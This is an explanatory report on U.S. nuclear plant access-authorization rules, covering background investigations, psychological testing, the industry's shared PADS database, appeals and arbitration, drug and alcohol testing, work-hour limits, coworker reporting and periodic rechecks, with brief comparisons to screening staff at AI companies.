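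The MMPI-2 has 567 items, according to *Personality dimensions, depression, and eating behavior in individuals seeking bariatric surgery*, a medical study that used the test. Its ten clinical scales, which include Depression, Paranoia and Psychopathic Deviate, cover major categories of abnormal behavior. Three further scales help detect people who exaggerate or play down their symptoms. None of the ten clinical scales was designed to measure disloyalty or a willingness to take bribes. The Psychopathic Deviate scale may come closest, since it deals partly with conflict with authority, but many people who clash with their bosses would never sabotage equipment.

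Job applicants have a reason to look healthy on a psychological test. Pearson, the test's publisher, provides a sample report on a male applicant whose highest score was on the Hysteria scale. According to the report, 3.95 percent of the 1,138 men in the test's general comparison group had their highest score on that scale and reached at least 65 on it. (Scores have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so 65 is high.) Only 1.34 percent of male nuclear plant applicants had a comparable result. Healthier people may apply to work at nuclear plants, or applicants may answer more carefully when a job is at stake, but the percentages alone aren't enough to tell which.

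Some research supports the scales meant to detect this kind of careful answering. *Clinical Consultation in the Workplace*, a paper on a later version of the test called the MMPI-2-RF, cites studies in which the test distinguished people who under-reported their problems from people who did not. It separates those who are managing the impression they make from those who are deceiving themselves. The scales would help a psychologist notice that an applicant is hiding depression, but an applicant who is hiding a plan to steal something may have no symptoms to conceal and could answer all 567 items honestly.

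In *Nuclear Power*, an article for security managers, Baird and Hammond (1982) distinguished a test's reliability (whether it gives consistent results) from its validity (whether it measures what it is supposed to). They argued that two methods are always better than one, and that most professionals combine a written test with a face-to-face interview. By that standard, the pipefitter gets the weaker version of the assessment unless her scores trigger an interview.

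Sabotage is so rare that even a valid test would be a poor way to identify the people who intend it. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 in every 100,000 applicants intend to do harm, and that a test flags 80 percent of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. It would flag 8 dangerous people and about 5,000 harmless ones. A licensee that rejected everyone flagged would turn away roughly 600 harmless applicants for each dangerous one, and 2 of the 10 would still get in. This is a good reason to use the scores to choose whom to interview, as the rule does, and to leave the decision to someone who has the rest of the file.

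Nuclear plants have had very few saboteurs, which also makes it hard to find out whether the MMPI works as a security screen. Researchers would need enough saboteurs to compare with ordinary workers. There is a stronger case for using the test to find illness or instability that could impair someone's judgment on the job.

The results also depend on how carefully licensees give the test. The NRC's *Improper Administration and Control of Psychological Tests* (1988) warned them that badly supervised testing cannot assure valid results. Some had to retest people in a controlled setting, or suspend those people's access until the licensees had evaluated the new results. The NRC also took enforcement action against a licensee for not giving tests as it had promised in its security plan.

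### A timeline for an outage worker

The information that investigators collect is valid for 30 calendar days. A licensee can't gather it in the spring and use it to approve a worker in the fall, so much of the checking for an outage has to happen in the weeks just before it. The pipefitter's case might go like this, if one former employer fails to answer and the FBI record contains a problem:

| Day | What happens |
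|---|---|
| 1 (Monday) | She signs the consent form, completes her history, gives fingerprints and takes the psychological test. The contractor contacts her employers and references and orders a credit report. |
| 4 (Thursday) | One employer has let three business days pass. The contractor records this and looks for another source. |
| 8 (Monday) | The FBI record arrives. It lists an arrest three years ago with no outcome. |
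| 9 (Tuesday) | The licensee is considering a denial, so it shows her the record. |
| 19 (Friday) | Her minimum 10 days to begin a challenge run out. |
| 31 (Wednesday) | The information from day 1 reaches its 30-day limit. |

The one-week wait for the FBI's reply and the prompt completion of every first-day step are assumptions. The other intervals come from the two rules. If she challenges the arrest record and the police agency takes a month to respond, some of her other checks will expire and need to be renewed, and the outage may be over by then. If her record is clean and her employers respond promptly, the rules allow the licensee to decide as soon as the last result comes in.

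Neither rule gives a typical processing time or total cost per person. The licensee pays a fingerprint fee for each applicant, which covers the FBI's charge and the NRC's handling. The NRC posts the current total on its website. The fee includes one free resubmission if the FBI can't classify the prints. SAVE costs nothing. The remaining costs are the credit report, the investigators' time and the psychologist, at prices the licensee or contractor negotiates. A reactor operator's assessment presumably costs more than the pipefitter's, because it always includes an interview.

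Many outage workers travel from plant to plant, and for them the process is much shorter. If the pipefitter leaves on good terms and applies somewhere else, how much she must repeat depends on how long she has been without access:

| Time without access | Employment history check | Psychological assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | Not repeated | Not repeated |
| 31 to 365 days | Completed within 5 business days after access resumes | Not repeated |
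| More than 365 days but less than 3 years | Covers the time since she last had access | Repeated |
| 3 years or more | Full three-year check | Repeated |

A worker returning after a gap of 30 days or less only has to renew her consent, update her personal history and prove her identity again. After a gap of a few months, she can be back at work before the employment check is finished. If the check runs late for reasons outside the licensee's control, and the licensee knows of nothing potentially disqualifying from the past five years, the licensee can take another five business days to finish it. If the check still isn't complete by then, the licensee must withdraw her access until it is.

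Licensees can also rely on information that other licensees have already gathered. One licensee can send a worker's criminal history file to another at her written request, so the second doesn't have to take new fingerprints. Sharing makes the whole system cost much less, because the first plant does most of the investigation and later plants add to it. But a mistake by the first plant can also count against the worker, or in her favor, for years.

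### What the investigation leaves out

The largest omission is foreign influence. The rule does not require anyone to ask the pipefitter about relatives abroad, contact with foreign officials, travel, foreign property or income, or a second passport. Applicants for a security clearance must answer questions about most of these. The turbine specialist's visa check shows that he is allowed to be in the country, but not whether a foreign government has leverage over him. An American citizen with a large secret debt to a foreign official could truthfully answer every question the rule specifically requires.

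A licensee may ask more, since the rule sets only a minimum and leaves the personal history questions open. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is mainly concerned with sabotage, and its June notice describes the design basis threat as focused on "non-state actors", such as terrorists. That may explain why foreign governments get so little attention. AI companies have a different problem, because a foreign government is among the most likely buyers of stolen model weights.

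The investigation also covers only part of the pipefitter's finances. A credit report shows what she owes and whether she pays on time, but not her savings or who has been paying her, so it is more useful for identifying someone who might take a bribe than someone who already has. The rule requires no bank statements, tax returns or polygraph examination. It also doesn't require interviews with neighbors or former spouses, who sometimes know about money or drinking that no database records. The employment check covers only the past three years, so no one would have to contact an employer who fired her for theft four years ago without calling the police.

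## The employer's decision, appeals and shared records

When the pipefitter's last check comes back, her file goes to the licensee's reviewing official, who decides on her access. No government agency approves the decision. It also affects her access at other plants, because other licensees can rely on an approval and have to act on a denial.

### How the reviewing official decides

The reviewing official has to weigh the whole file, including anything the Nuclear Energy Institute's guidance calls "potentially disqualifying information". Examples are criminal records, bankruptcies, tax liens, bad references, signs of drug or alcohol abuse, and differences between what the applicant said and what investigators found.

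Despite the name, little of this information disqualifies anyone by itself. The official judges it against the licensee's own criteria. If the applicant's account conflicts with the records, the official must also decide whether she made an innocent mistake, such as giving the wrong month for leaving a job, or deliberately left something out.

Refusing an applicant is easier than approving one. The official must evaluate everything the rule requires before granting access, but can deny it as soon as one disqualifying fact turns up. Because the information is valid for only 30 days, the official must also repeat checks if a hard case stays open for long.

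The few fixed penalties come from the NRC's fitness-for-duty rule, 10 CFR Part 26, and cover drugs and alcohol. Anyone who tampers with a test or refuses to take one is permanently denied access. Anyone who uses, sells or possesses illegal drugs in a plant's protected area, or drinks there, loses access for at least five years. So does anyone who resigns or withdraws an application before being penalized for a first positive test. Someone who fails a first test and doesn't quit can regain access after a professional finds them fit for duty. They must then take at least 15 unannounced tests, normally over three years.

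The access rule leaves almost everything else to judgment. It gives no reason, but a likely one is that the same fact can mean different things. A bankruptcy might follow a gambling habit or a child's illness, whereas a substituted urine sample has few innocent explanations. The drawback is that two plants with different criteria could judge the same bankruptcy differently.

A government clearance decision is more formal than a nuclear plant's access decision. The government applies published guidelines, and the person can contest the result before an administrative judge. In the Department of Energy's *PSH-19-0033* (2019), for example, a judge refused a clearance under the guidelines on alcohol and psychological conditions. A plant's reviewing official works for the employer, and the reasons for a decision stay in a confidential file.

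### Denial, termination and withdrawal

A worker's access can end, or fail to begin, in four ways:

| Outcome | When it happens | Effect at other plants |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable termination | She no longer needs access, and nothing counts against her | She can return through the shortened process |
| Administrative withdrawal | A check is late, or the licensee is still looking into a concern | Other licensees can see the hold while it lasts |
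| Denial | The official finds that an applicant is not trustworthy and reliable | She can't enter until she passes a full new screening |
| Unfavorable termination | The official takes access away from someone who had it, because she is untrustworthy, unfit for duty or has broken the program's rules | She can't enter until she passes a full new screening |

Administrative withdrawal lets a licensee act on weak evidence without permanently marking someone's record. Suppose a coworker reports that a mechanic has been asking odd questions about alarm systems. If the reviewing official has reason to doubt the mechanic's reliability, he or she must suspend or end the mechanic's access during the investigation. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a licensee that administratively withdraws someone's access for reasons outside the person's control may not describe the withdrawal as a denial, even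 when another plant asks. If the outstanding check finds no problems, the licensee must immediately remove anything in the person's records that links them to the withdrawal.

An application that lapses can still leave a record. If the pipefitter's job falls through after investigators have found something potentially disqualifying, the guidance still requires the licensee to evaluate it and share the result. The licensee has nothing to share if the job falls through before investigators have completed any check or found anything worrying.

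### The industry's shared database

The rule requires licensees to share these outcomes but doesn't name a system. The industry uses its own Personnel Access Data System, or PADS. Areva's *Nuclear Measurement plays an important role in Nuclear Power Plant staffing* (2010), a news brief from the French nuclear company that then ran the database, traces it to a group of utilities that wanted to staff plants faster. They agreed on rules in 1988 and had the system running by 1989. The Nuclear Energy Institute took over supervision in 1994. By December 2010, PADS served all 104 operating U.S. reactors and held records on more than 400,000 workers.

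These figures are old, and PADS may have lost members since. In an undated industry forum thread about whether workers can appeal a PADS entry, a user named Rennhack writes that Mirion Technologies became the system's operator through mergers and that two plant owners, Entergy and NextEra, don't use it. A forum post is weak evidence, and the NRC's rule would still require any licensee outside PADS to share the same information.

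PADS mainly shows a licensee which checks a worker has passed, when she passed them, and who holds the records. An entry includes the dates of her psychological evaluation and last drug test, along with her citizenship, Social Security number and physical description. If a plant has denied her access, the entry gives the date and the company that holds "additional information". To learn the reasons, a licensee must ask that company and have her signed release. Looking her up in PADS therefore doesn't reveal the details of her debts or diagnoses.

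If a plant learns something that casts doubt on a worker who also has access to another plant, it must tell the other plant's reviewing official the same day. That official then decides whether to act.

A licensee that relies on another operator's screening must make sure that the other program followed the NRC's rule. The common guidance makes this easier because licensees promise to follow it when they join PADS. If a licensee writes the guidance into its security plan, the guidance becomes enforceable in the same way as an NRC rule.

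One licensee's lenient decision could also settle a worker's case at later plants. Under the guidance, an official who discovers potentially disqualifying information should suspend the worker's access unless an earlier licensee has reviewed that information and resolved it in the worker's favor.

How much of the screening a returning worker must repeat depends on how long she has been without access. A contractor with a licensee-approved program can prevent such a gap by keeping a pipefitter's completed checks current between outages, as long as she stays under behavioral observation and random drug testing. If she spends more than 30 days in a row outside any qualifying program, the licensee must end her access.

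### Why one denial closes every plant

The ban on denied workers covers even escorted visits. Without it, someone whom one plant had identified as a possible saboteur could still visit another. To enforce the ban, the guidance has licensees check visitors against the database at least once a day, before they first go in. It exempts NRC employees and emergency crews.

Under the guidance, a worker who has been denied access can get it later only if the plant that denied her reverses its decision or another licensee examines the reasons and decides that she is trustworthy. PADS won't accept a new application while a five-year or permanent drug or alcohol ban is in force.

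This is hard on a worker denied by mistake. Suppose a former employer confuses the pipefitter with someone it fired for theft, and the reviewing official believes the employer. She must report the denial whenever she applies to another plant. Another licensee could clear her, but the rule doesn't oblige any company to consider her. A contractor that needs several hundred people within weeks has little reason to spend time on a disputed case. If she makes her living from outages, one error could end her career. A shared register for AI companies would carry the same risk.

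The record of a denial may also be kept longer than the evidence behind it. Under the guidance, licensees must be able to identify everyone denied access since 1 January 1997, but the rule requires them to keep the supporting records for only five years, or until any legal proceedings end. In June 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed cutting the five years to three. A worker who challenges an old entry could find that nobody still has the documents she needs to prove her case.

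### Appeals inside the company

The licensee must tell the pipefitter why it denied her, let her add information, and give her "an impartial and independent internal management review" if she asks for one. She can also request all the information behind the decision, but the licensee may black out the names of sources. That could make it hard for her to show that a former employer confused her with someone else.

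The guidance requires the reviewer to be at least as senior as the official who made the decision and to come from outside the screening staff. If the reviewer sides with the worker, the licensee must correct its records. She has no access during the review. The rule sets no deadline for it, so she could win after the outage has ended.

The person who reviews a worker's denial of access still works for the company that denied it. Rayment (2016) complained to the NRC's chairman that the plant operator Exelon used unfair procedures to deny or revoke access. Rayment was writing for a local of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) that represented 230 workers at Exelon's Oyster Creek plant.

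Under the guidance, workers who lose existing access can ask for a further review, but first-time applicants can't. A panel hears the case, with one member for the licensee, one for the worker, and one independent reviewer. The panel decides by majority, and the licensee must accept the result unless it would violate NRC requirements. The two sides split the cost and can't cross-examine witnesses. The review excludes medical and fitness-for-duty cases, which may account for many of the disputes.

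### The fight over labor arbitrators

Unionized workers may have a stronger remedy. Their contracts often send disputes to an arbitrator, a private decision-maker whom the employer and the union choose together. Operators and unions disagreed over whether an arbitrator could restore a worker's access as well as her job.

The leading case, *Exelon Generation Company, LLC v. Local 15* (Posner, 2012), began when Exelon fired two employees. One had failed a drug and alcohol test and lied about his substance abuse, and the other had lied about his alcohol abuse. Exelon decided that the lies made both men untrustworthy and revoked their access. When their union, IBEW Local 15, took the cases toward arbitration, Exelon went to court, arguing that an arbitrator could order it to rehire the men but not to restore their access. Rehiring alone would have been useless to them because their jobs required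 access. *IBEW Nuclear Plant Workers Win Court Case* (2012), in the union's newspaper, The Electrical Worker, reports that several members had already won at arbitration and still couldn't go back to work.

On 29 March 2012 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, ruled for the union. It held that arbitrators may review a denial and order the plant to restore access, according to the Wisconsin Law Journal's *Labor — nuclear power plants — security clearance* (2012). The court relied partly on the rule's history, finding "no doubt" that the original 1991 version had allowed arbitration. An amended footnote in the Seventh Circuit's *Exelon Generation Company, LLC v. Local 15* (2012) cites the NRC's 1991 statement that a person wrongly denied access could also sue in state or federal court.

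Judge Richard Posner, who was not on the panel, agreed that the court had read the law correctly but called the result "disturbing". He argued that arbitrators tend to compromise because one who always favors the same side soon stops getting work. In a firing case, this often means reinstating the worker without back pay and with a final warning. Posner thought such a compromise could put a dishonest drug user back inside a nuclear plant. He acknowledged that arbitrators also want a reputation for competence, which creates some pressure against compromising.

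Posner was at least as worried that the government had no part in these decisions. At plants without a union, he wrote, employers had "carte blanche" to revoke access. He wanted the NRC or Congress to create a government review that both employers and workers could use, but neither has done so.

The NRC's staff disagreed with the ruling, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *NRC Staff Recommends Ending Rulemaking on Third Party Reviews of Access Authorization* (2019). In 2015 the staff asked the commissioners for a fast-tracked rule to give licensees the final decision. In 2016 the commissioners instead ordered a rulemaking at normal speed and told the staff to include a robust appeal process for workers.

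The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff changed its mind after seeing how arbitration had worked. *Access Authorization and Fitness-for-Duty Determinations* (2019) reports, using figures from the IBEW, that 371 of the union's members lost their access and their jobs over 32 years. Of these, 46 went to arbitration and 14 returned to work, and the NRC knew of no harm to safety or security from any of the 14. The staff also estimated that a new rule would have a net cost of $4.5 million.

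Fewer than a third of the cases ended in reinstatement, which suggests that arbitrators did not routinely send people back to work. But the figures come only from the union's locals and may be incomplete. Fourteen people are also too few to show that reinstatement is safe. Even if one in 50 reinstated workers went on to cause serious trouble, there would be about a 75 percent chance that none of the 14 would.

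In August 2019 the commissioners voted 3–1 to drop the rulemaking. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Ends Rulemaking on Third Party Reviews of Access Authorization* (2019) summarizes their reasons. Commissioner Jeff Baran said that NRC rules had always allowed arbitration. Commissioner Annie Caputo dissented, pointing out that under 73.56 "only a licensee" may grant unescorted access. A licensee that obeyed an arbitrator could therefore break an NRC rule.

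An arbitrator had already ordered Exelon to remove disqualifying information about a worker from the industry's shared database, and Exelon complied. The NRC requires licensees to keep such information there, so it issued Exelon a noncited violation, a minor finding without a formal notice of violation. The worker never returned to the plant, but another licensee might have looked him up and found no sign of the denial.

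The industry's guidance, dated two years after the Seventh Circuit's ruling, still says that no third party may overturn a licensee's decision. Baran told the staff in 2019 that guidance should match the NRC's position that arbitration is allowed. A union worker therefore has a good argument for going to an arbitrator, while a nonunion worker must rely on the company's own procedures or a lawsuit.

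### Audits, inspections and enforcement

The NRC does not review individual decisions, so catching a careless program depends largely on other safeguards, including screening the screeners themselves and regular audits. The licensee must have its whole program audited about every 24 months, and services that contractors provide off site about every 12. The guidance allows a margin of 25 percent, so the intervals can reach 30 and 15 months.

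The auditors can't come from the program's management or from the staff who run it. At least one must have experience with this kind of screening. The auditors must judge whether the program is effective and report problems and their causes to senior management. Contracts must let the licensee audit a contractor without warning and take away copies of its records.

Several licensees can share one audit of a contractor they all use. This saves the contractor from dozens of near-identical visits, but if the auditors miss a forged employment check, it goes undetected at every plant that relies on the audit.

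The NRC can inspect a program and review records in the shared database. It can also penalize a licensee that skips part of the screening. By 1988, it had penalized one licensee for not giving psychological tests that the licensee had promised. In Exelon's case, the company had done the screening but then deleted the result.

In June 2026, the NRC proposed lengthening the audit intervals to 36 months for a licensee's own program and 24 months for off-site contractors. Contractors would still be audited more often because licensees see less of their daily work. If the NRC adopts the change and the 25 percent margin still applies, a licensee's program could go 45 months between audits.

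## Testing, observation and rechecks after access is granted

The file used to grant the pipefitter access can't show a drinking problem, a debt or a grudge that develops after she starts work. While she has access, the licensee therefore tests her for drugs and alcohol, trains her and her coworkers to report worrying behavior, and repeats some of the original checks if she stays long enough. The NRC's fitness-for-duty rule, 10 CFR Part 26, covers the testing, and its access rule, 10 CFR 73.56, covers the rest.

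### When plants test

Part 26 requires licensees to test workers for drugs and alcohol on five occasions:

- before granting unescorted access
- at random, without warning, while the worker has access
- for cause, when a worker seems impaired or the licensee gets credible information about drug or alcohol abuse
- after an event, such as a serious injury or a radiation release, to which the worker's error may have contributed
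- as follow-up, once a worker who broke the drug and alcohol policy has returned

Tests before access catch the most people. They found about two thirds of violations in 2017, and random tests found most of the rest, according to draft NRC figures in slides published by SAMHSA (the federal Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration).

The balance is different for the licensees' own employees. In draft figures for the following year, published by SAMHSA (2019), pre-access tests accounted for 74.8 percent of contractors' violations but only 28.3 percent of employees'. Random tests accounted for 14.3 percent of contractors' violations and 46.5 percent of employees'. Part of the reason is how often each group takes each test. A contractor who moves between plants may take many pre-access tests, whereas an employee may take one in a career.

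### From specimen to sanction

Suppose the random draw picks the pipefitter. She normally gives a urine specimen behind a privacy screen and has up to three hours to do so. If she can't, she has five business days to have a physician look for a medical reason. If the physician finds none, or she can't get an appointment in time, the licensee treats the failure as a refusal to be tested and bars her permanently. In June 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed allowing 10 business days when the worker has a good reason for the delay.

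A laboratory certified by the Department of Health and Human Services screens the specimen for drugs, including marijuana, cocaine, amphetamines, PCP and several opioids, and checks that it is genuine, undiluted urine. A specimen that fails the drug screen gets a second, more specific test. Licensees can add other drugs to the panel after asking local police, hospitals or counselors what people in the area are using.

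A physician called a medical review officer then talks to the pipefitter and decides whether a positive result has a legitimate explanation, such as a prescription. If the officer confirms the result, the pipefitter can ask for a second laboratory to retest her specimen.

If a worker admits taking her husband's painkillers, the medical review officer currently reports that she misused a prescription, but the test counts as positive only if an examination also finds clinical signs of drug abuse. The NRC's June proposal would remove the requirement for clinical signs, which the rules for federal employees and transportation workers do not have. This is one of the few changes in the proposal that would make the program stricter.

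Alcohol tests normally use breath and give an immediate result. Under Part 26, a worker fails at a blood alcohol concentration of 0.04 percent, at 0.03 after an hour on duty, or at 0.02 after two hours. The limit falls because the body breaks down alcohol during the shift, so a worker with a low reading two hours into a shift may have arrived with a higher concentration.

A worker loses access for at least 14 days after a first confirmed positive test and for at least five years after a second. Cheating brings a permanent ban, so someone who expects to fail for the first time would seem better off taking the test honestly. But a licensee can impose harsher penalties than the rule requires, and one of the men in the Exelon case lost his job after a failed test. A worker who expects to be fired either way has less reason to be honest.

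Drug results take days, and the worker may stay on the job in the meantime. Moltzen (2026), in *Nuclear Plants Reported More Than 1,100 Drug or Alcohol Testing Violations*, describes a licensed reactor operator at the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee who was randomly selected for testing on 17 July 2025 and was on duty as an operator two days later. The laboratory reported on 28 July that his specimen contained cocaine metabolites well above the federal cutoff. When he took a test two months later to regain access, he failed again. Random testing can therefore identify workers who use drugs, but it does little to keep an impaired worker away from the controls that day, which depends on the people nearby noticing the impairment.

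Laboratories also make mistakes. To catch them, licensees send in disguised samples whose contents they know, usually at least 10 every quarter. The NRC says these samples reveal unsatisfactory work every year. Some laboratories have missed drugs because staff ignored procedures, mixed chemicals wrongly or used poorly maintained equipment. Since a few laboratories serve most of the industry, one laboratory's error usually affects many plants. The proposal would keep the disguised samples but end the licensees' own yearly audits of the laboratories, on the grounds that government experts already inspect each laboratory twice a year. That seems a sensible trade, because the samples test whether staff follow the procedures that auditors read.

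### How many workers fail or cheat

Each licensee must compile figures on its testing program, including the number of tests, the results for employees and for contractors, and the number of attempts to cheat by type, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The totals for recent years are:

| | 2017 (draft) | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People tested | 148,357 | Not reported |
| Violations | 1,143 | 1,174 |
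| Attempts to cheat | Not reported | 293 |
| Share of all people tested with a violation | 0.77 percent | Not reported |
| Positive rate on random tests | 0.44 percent | Not reported |

According to NRC slides that Moltzen describes, 2025 had the most violations in five years and a record number of cheating attempts. But the number of people tested may also have changed, so the number of violations doesn't show whether workers are more likely to fail than they were in 2017. The record number of detected cheating attempts could also reflect better detection by collectors and laboratories.

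The 0.44 percent rate is the most useful of these for judging the people already inside the plant. Roughly one random test in 230 found a problem. The rate probably understates drug use, since it misses people who cheated successfully or last used drugs too long ago for the test to detect.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) says that identified attempts to cheat the test make up about 25 to 30 percent of drug-testing violations each year. In 2025, they accounted for 293 of 1,174 violations. The worker usually submits something that did not come from their own body, such as synthetic urine, and the privacy screen makes this fairly easy. According to the NRC's 2018 slides, at least 60 percent of attempts never lead to a laboratory test. The annual statistics on which drugs nuclear workers use therefore leave out many of the workers most determined to hide their drug use.

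As a remedy, the NRC proposes letting licensees use saliva for any test. They can currently do so only when they have a reason to watch the collection, such as suspected cheating. A collector can watch someone use a mouth swab without the embarrassment of watching them urinate, which makes swapping the specimen much harder.

### The plan to halve random testing for most employees

Licensees must currently run enough random tests each year to equal 50 percent of the workers in the program. The NRC wants to lower the rate to 25 percent for most licensee employees. It bases this on about 35 years of annual reports, in which contractors tested positive two to three times as often as employees on pre-access and random tests. The 2017 slides put the gap at three to four times. The NRC also says employees rarely try to cheat on the tests.

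The 50 percent rate would remain for contractors and vendors, licensed reactor operators, security personnel, the staff who run the testing program, and supervisors who direct safety or security work. The Watts Bar operator's case is good evidence that random testing finds people whom nobody suspected, but not evidence against this cut, because he would be as likely to be randomly tested as before.

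An annual testing rate of 50 percent reaches fewer than half the workers, because each person goes back into the pool after a test, so some are picked twice and others not at all. If the plant makes many small draws through the year, a worker's chance of at least one test is roughly 1 − e^(−r), where r is the annual rate. This is 39 percent at the present rate and 22 percent at the proposed one. Over three years, the chance would fall from 78 percent to 53 percent. An employee who used drugs regularly could reasonably hope to go several years without a test.

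The change would eliminate an estimated 12,600 tests a year, according to Moltzen, which implies that it would affect about 50,000 employees. If those tests found violations at the 2017 random rate for all workers, they would catch about 55 people a year. The true number is probably lower, perhaps a few dozen across the industry, because that rate includes contractors. The effect on deterrence is harder to estimate. Employees' low positive rate may partly result from the 50 percent testing rate, or employees may simply be less likely to use drugs, and the NRC's figures can't separate the two explanations.

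New York State made a similar objection in its public comment, saying the NRC had provided no "substantive analysis" and should study the effects before halving the tests. The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers, the union that fought Exelon over arbitration, has also criticized the changes.

The list of people who would keep the higher rate also doesn't match the access rule's list of critical jobs. Network administrators and non-licensed operators are on the access rule's list, so they get closer background checks. Those who are licensee employees would apparently move to the 25 percent rate unless they also supervise safety or security work. The NRC doesn't explain why the two lists differ.

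Random testing works badly in a small workforce. At a site with 20 people, a 25 percent rate means five tests a year, and the staff might notice a pattern or work out that the year's tests are over. The proposal would require such sites to join a combined pool with other licensees, and an outside administrator would choose whom to test. Independent truck drivers already use such pools.

A separate proposal, published on 1 May 2026 for microreactors and other low-risk designs, would go further. It would let these plants test hair, or passively screen people for drugs and alcohol as they walk through an entrance portal, according to the law firm Pillsbury. A positive result from either would generally lead to a for-cause test instead of a penalty. Some plants could design their own fitness program if the dose from an accident would stay within 1 rem without operator action, or if no credible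 worker error could cause a dose above that limit. Pillsbury thinks unions may resist the portals.

### Limits on working hours

Part 26 treats exhaustion as a form of impairment. It limits working hours for people who operate or maintain equipment important to safety, for armed guards and alarm station operators, and for certain firefighters, chemists and radiation specialists. Under section 26.205, none of them may work more than:

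- 16 hours in any 24-hour period
- 26 hours in any 48-hour period
- 72 hours in any seven-day period

They must also have at least 10 hours off between shifts, or eight when a crew is changing schedules, and 34 consecutive hours off in every nine days.

A worker could stay within all of these limits and still work six 12-hour shifts every week of the year. To prevent that, the licensee must either give workers a minimum number of days off, which depends on their job and shift length, or keep each worker's average at or below 54 hours a week over a period of up to six weeks. The days-off requirement is looser during outages, when plants need the most labor. The limits also apply to the pipefitter if she works on safety equipment, even though she is a contractor who may be there for only a month.

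A licensee can waive the limits for a worker when it must prevent or correct a condition that threatens safety or security. A supervisor must first assess the worker face to face. The NRC proposes to allow more of these assessments by video, with a trained person in the room to notice signs that video can't convey, such as the smell of alcohol. It says waivers have declined since the limits took effect in 2009, and it would stop requiring licensees to report them every year, though they would still have to keep the records for inspectors. But the NRC knows about the decline from the annual reports, and without them it would be slower to notice if waivers became common again.

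The proposal would also create an exception for "sequestration events", when a storm, an epidemic or a local failure such as a washed-out road forces staff to stay on site. For up to 60 days, the licensee could use alternative limits like those the NRC approved for individual plants during the COVID-19 pandemic. After that, it would need an exemption.

### The duty to report coworkers

Everyone in the access program must watch everyone else in it, and reporting isn't limited to supervisors. Before the pipefitter gets access, she must pass a comprehensive examination on recognizing behavior that could threaten the plant, including signs that someone might be planning sabotage. If she fails, she takes remedial training and tries again. Once she passes, she takes refresher training or passes the examination again about every 12 months. The licensee can teach the material by lecture, video, computer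 or assigned reading.

The Code of Federal Regulations requires a worker with access to report concerns about "any questionable behavior patterns or activities of others". She can go to the reviewing official, her supervisor or another manager named in the plant's procedures. A supervisor who receives a report must promptly pass it to the reviewing official, even if he thinks it is trivial. This matters when a mechanic argues with a guard, asks about alarm systems and lies about a sick day, each in front of a different supervisor, because the reviewing official may be the only person who hears about all three.

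The official must then reassess the mechanic's access, but can decide what the reassessment includes. The official might order a drug and alcohol test after a report of slurred speech, or new interviews after a report of unexplained trips. If the official has reason to doubt the mechanic, the mechanic's access stops until the reassessment is finished. The official may also tell the mechanic's supervisor if the report warrants further action.

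The rule doesn't list which behaviors to report. A list would be easier to teach, but workers might then ignore anything that wasn't on it. Without one, a pipefitter has to decide whether a coworker's bad temper is "questionable", and she may reasonably decide that it is none of her business.

The testing figures give a rough idea of how much observation finds. In 2018, for-cause tests, which are usually ordered because someone noticed something, accounted for 8.7 percent of employees' violations and 6.1 percent of contractors'. Random tests found more than five times as many violations among employees. This comparison slightly understates how well observation works, because a random test can detect cocaine used over the weekend in someone who shows no sign of it on Monday. Still, drunkenness and drug use are among the easiest problems for a coworker to recognize, and a plan to steal or sabotage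 something would leave fewer outward signs.

### Why colleagues stay silent

Research on government employees with security clearances suggests that people often notice more than they report. *Improving Supervisor and Co-Worker Reporting of Information of Security Concern* (Wood and Marshall-Mies, 2003), a study for the Defense Department's personnel security research center, found that employees were willing to report conduct with an obvious connection to security, such as giving classified documents to an unauthorized person. They were reluctant to report a colleague's personal problems, such as heavy drinking, because they did not see what those had to do with national security. Nuclear workers may see the connection more easily when a reactor operator drinks heavily than when a clerk with access to the plant's files has gambling debts.

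The consequences of a report also discourage people from making one. If the pipefitter reports the mechanic, the mechanic may lose his access that day, and without it he can't do his job. She will usually be unsure of what she saw and wrong about what it means, since most people who ask odd questions about alarms are curious or bored. The harm to him is immediate and visible, while the benefit is a small reduction in the chance of an event that has probably never happened at her plant.

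She may also fear for her own position. If the mechanic is denied access and asks to see the evidence, the licensee can withhold her name, but on a crew of six he may guess who reported him. Contractors also depend on one another for their next job, and few want a reputation for reporting workmates to security.

The access rule, however, gives her a reason to speak up, because it makes compliance with the program's procedures a condition of keeping access. In theory, she could lose her own job for staying silent. That threat is weak in practice, because the licensee would have to show that she noticed something and understood it.

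A licensee can make workers less reluctant to report a colleague more easily than it can prove that somebody kept quiet. Administrative withdrawal of access helps, because the reported worker has no denial on his record if the report proves groundless. The rule does not require the licensee to keep paying him during the inquiry, but doing so would probably help more, because a coworker could report a doubt without feeling that she had taken away his income.

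### Reporting one's own arrests

Workers must also report any action taken against them by the police or a court that could lead to jail or a court order, or that requires them to appear in court. This includes arrests, indictments, charges and convictions, but not parking violations, speeding tickets and similar minor matters. The licensee must tell workers about this duty in writing before granting them access.

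If the police arrest the pipefitter for drunk driving, she must "promptly" tell the reviewing official, her supervisor or another designated manager. The rule sets no deadline in hours or days for her report. The reviewing official must evaluate the report the day it arrives and decide again whether she should have access.

An arrest does not necessarily end her access. The official might learn that the police had confused her with someone else, or might refer her for an alcohol evaluation. Concealing the arrest is riskier, because the licensee can end her access solely for failing to report it.

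A weakness of self-reporting is that the people with the most to hide have the most reason to stay silent. If a worker doesn't report an arrest and her coworkers don't hear about it, the licensee may not find out until it next checks her criminal record, which could be almost five years away.

### What gets rechecked, and when

The longer a worker stays, the more her access depends on these repeat checks. The schedule is stricter for people in critical jobs, such as guards, reactor operators and network administrators.

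| Check | Most workers | Critical jobs | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisory review | Every year | Every year | Only where the supervisor sees too little of the worker to judge |
| Criminal history | Within 5 years | Within 3 years | Less often for licensees that join an arrest alert service |
| Credit history | Within 5 years | Within 3 years | No repeat checks for anyone |
| Psychological reassessment | None | Within 5 years | No change at ordinary plants |

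These are maximum intervals, and a licensee can recheck people in critical jobs more often if it thinks their work calls for it. The licensee must complete the criminal and credit checks within 30 days of each other, so that the reviewing official sees both together. If any required check is late, the licensee has to withdraw the worker's access until the check is finished. A psychologist who finds something worrying during a reassessment must tell the reviewing official within 24 hours.

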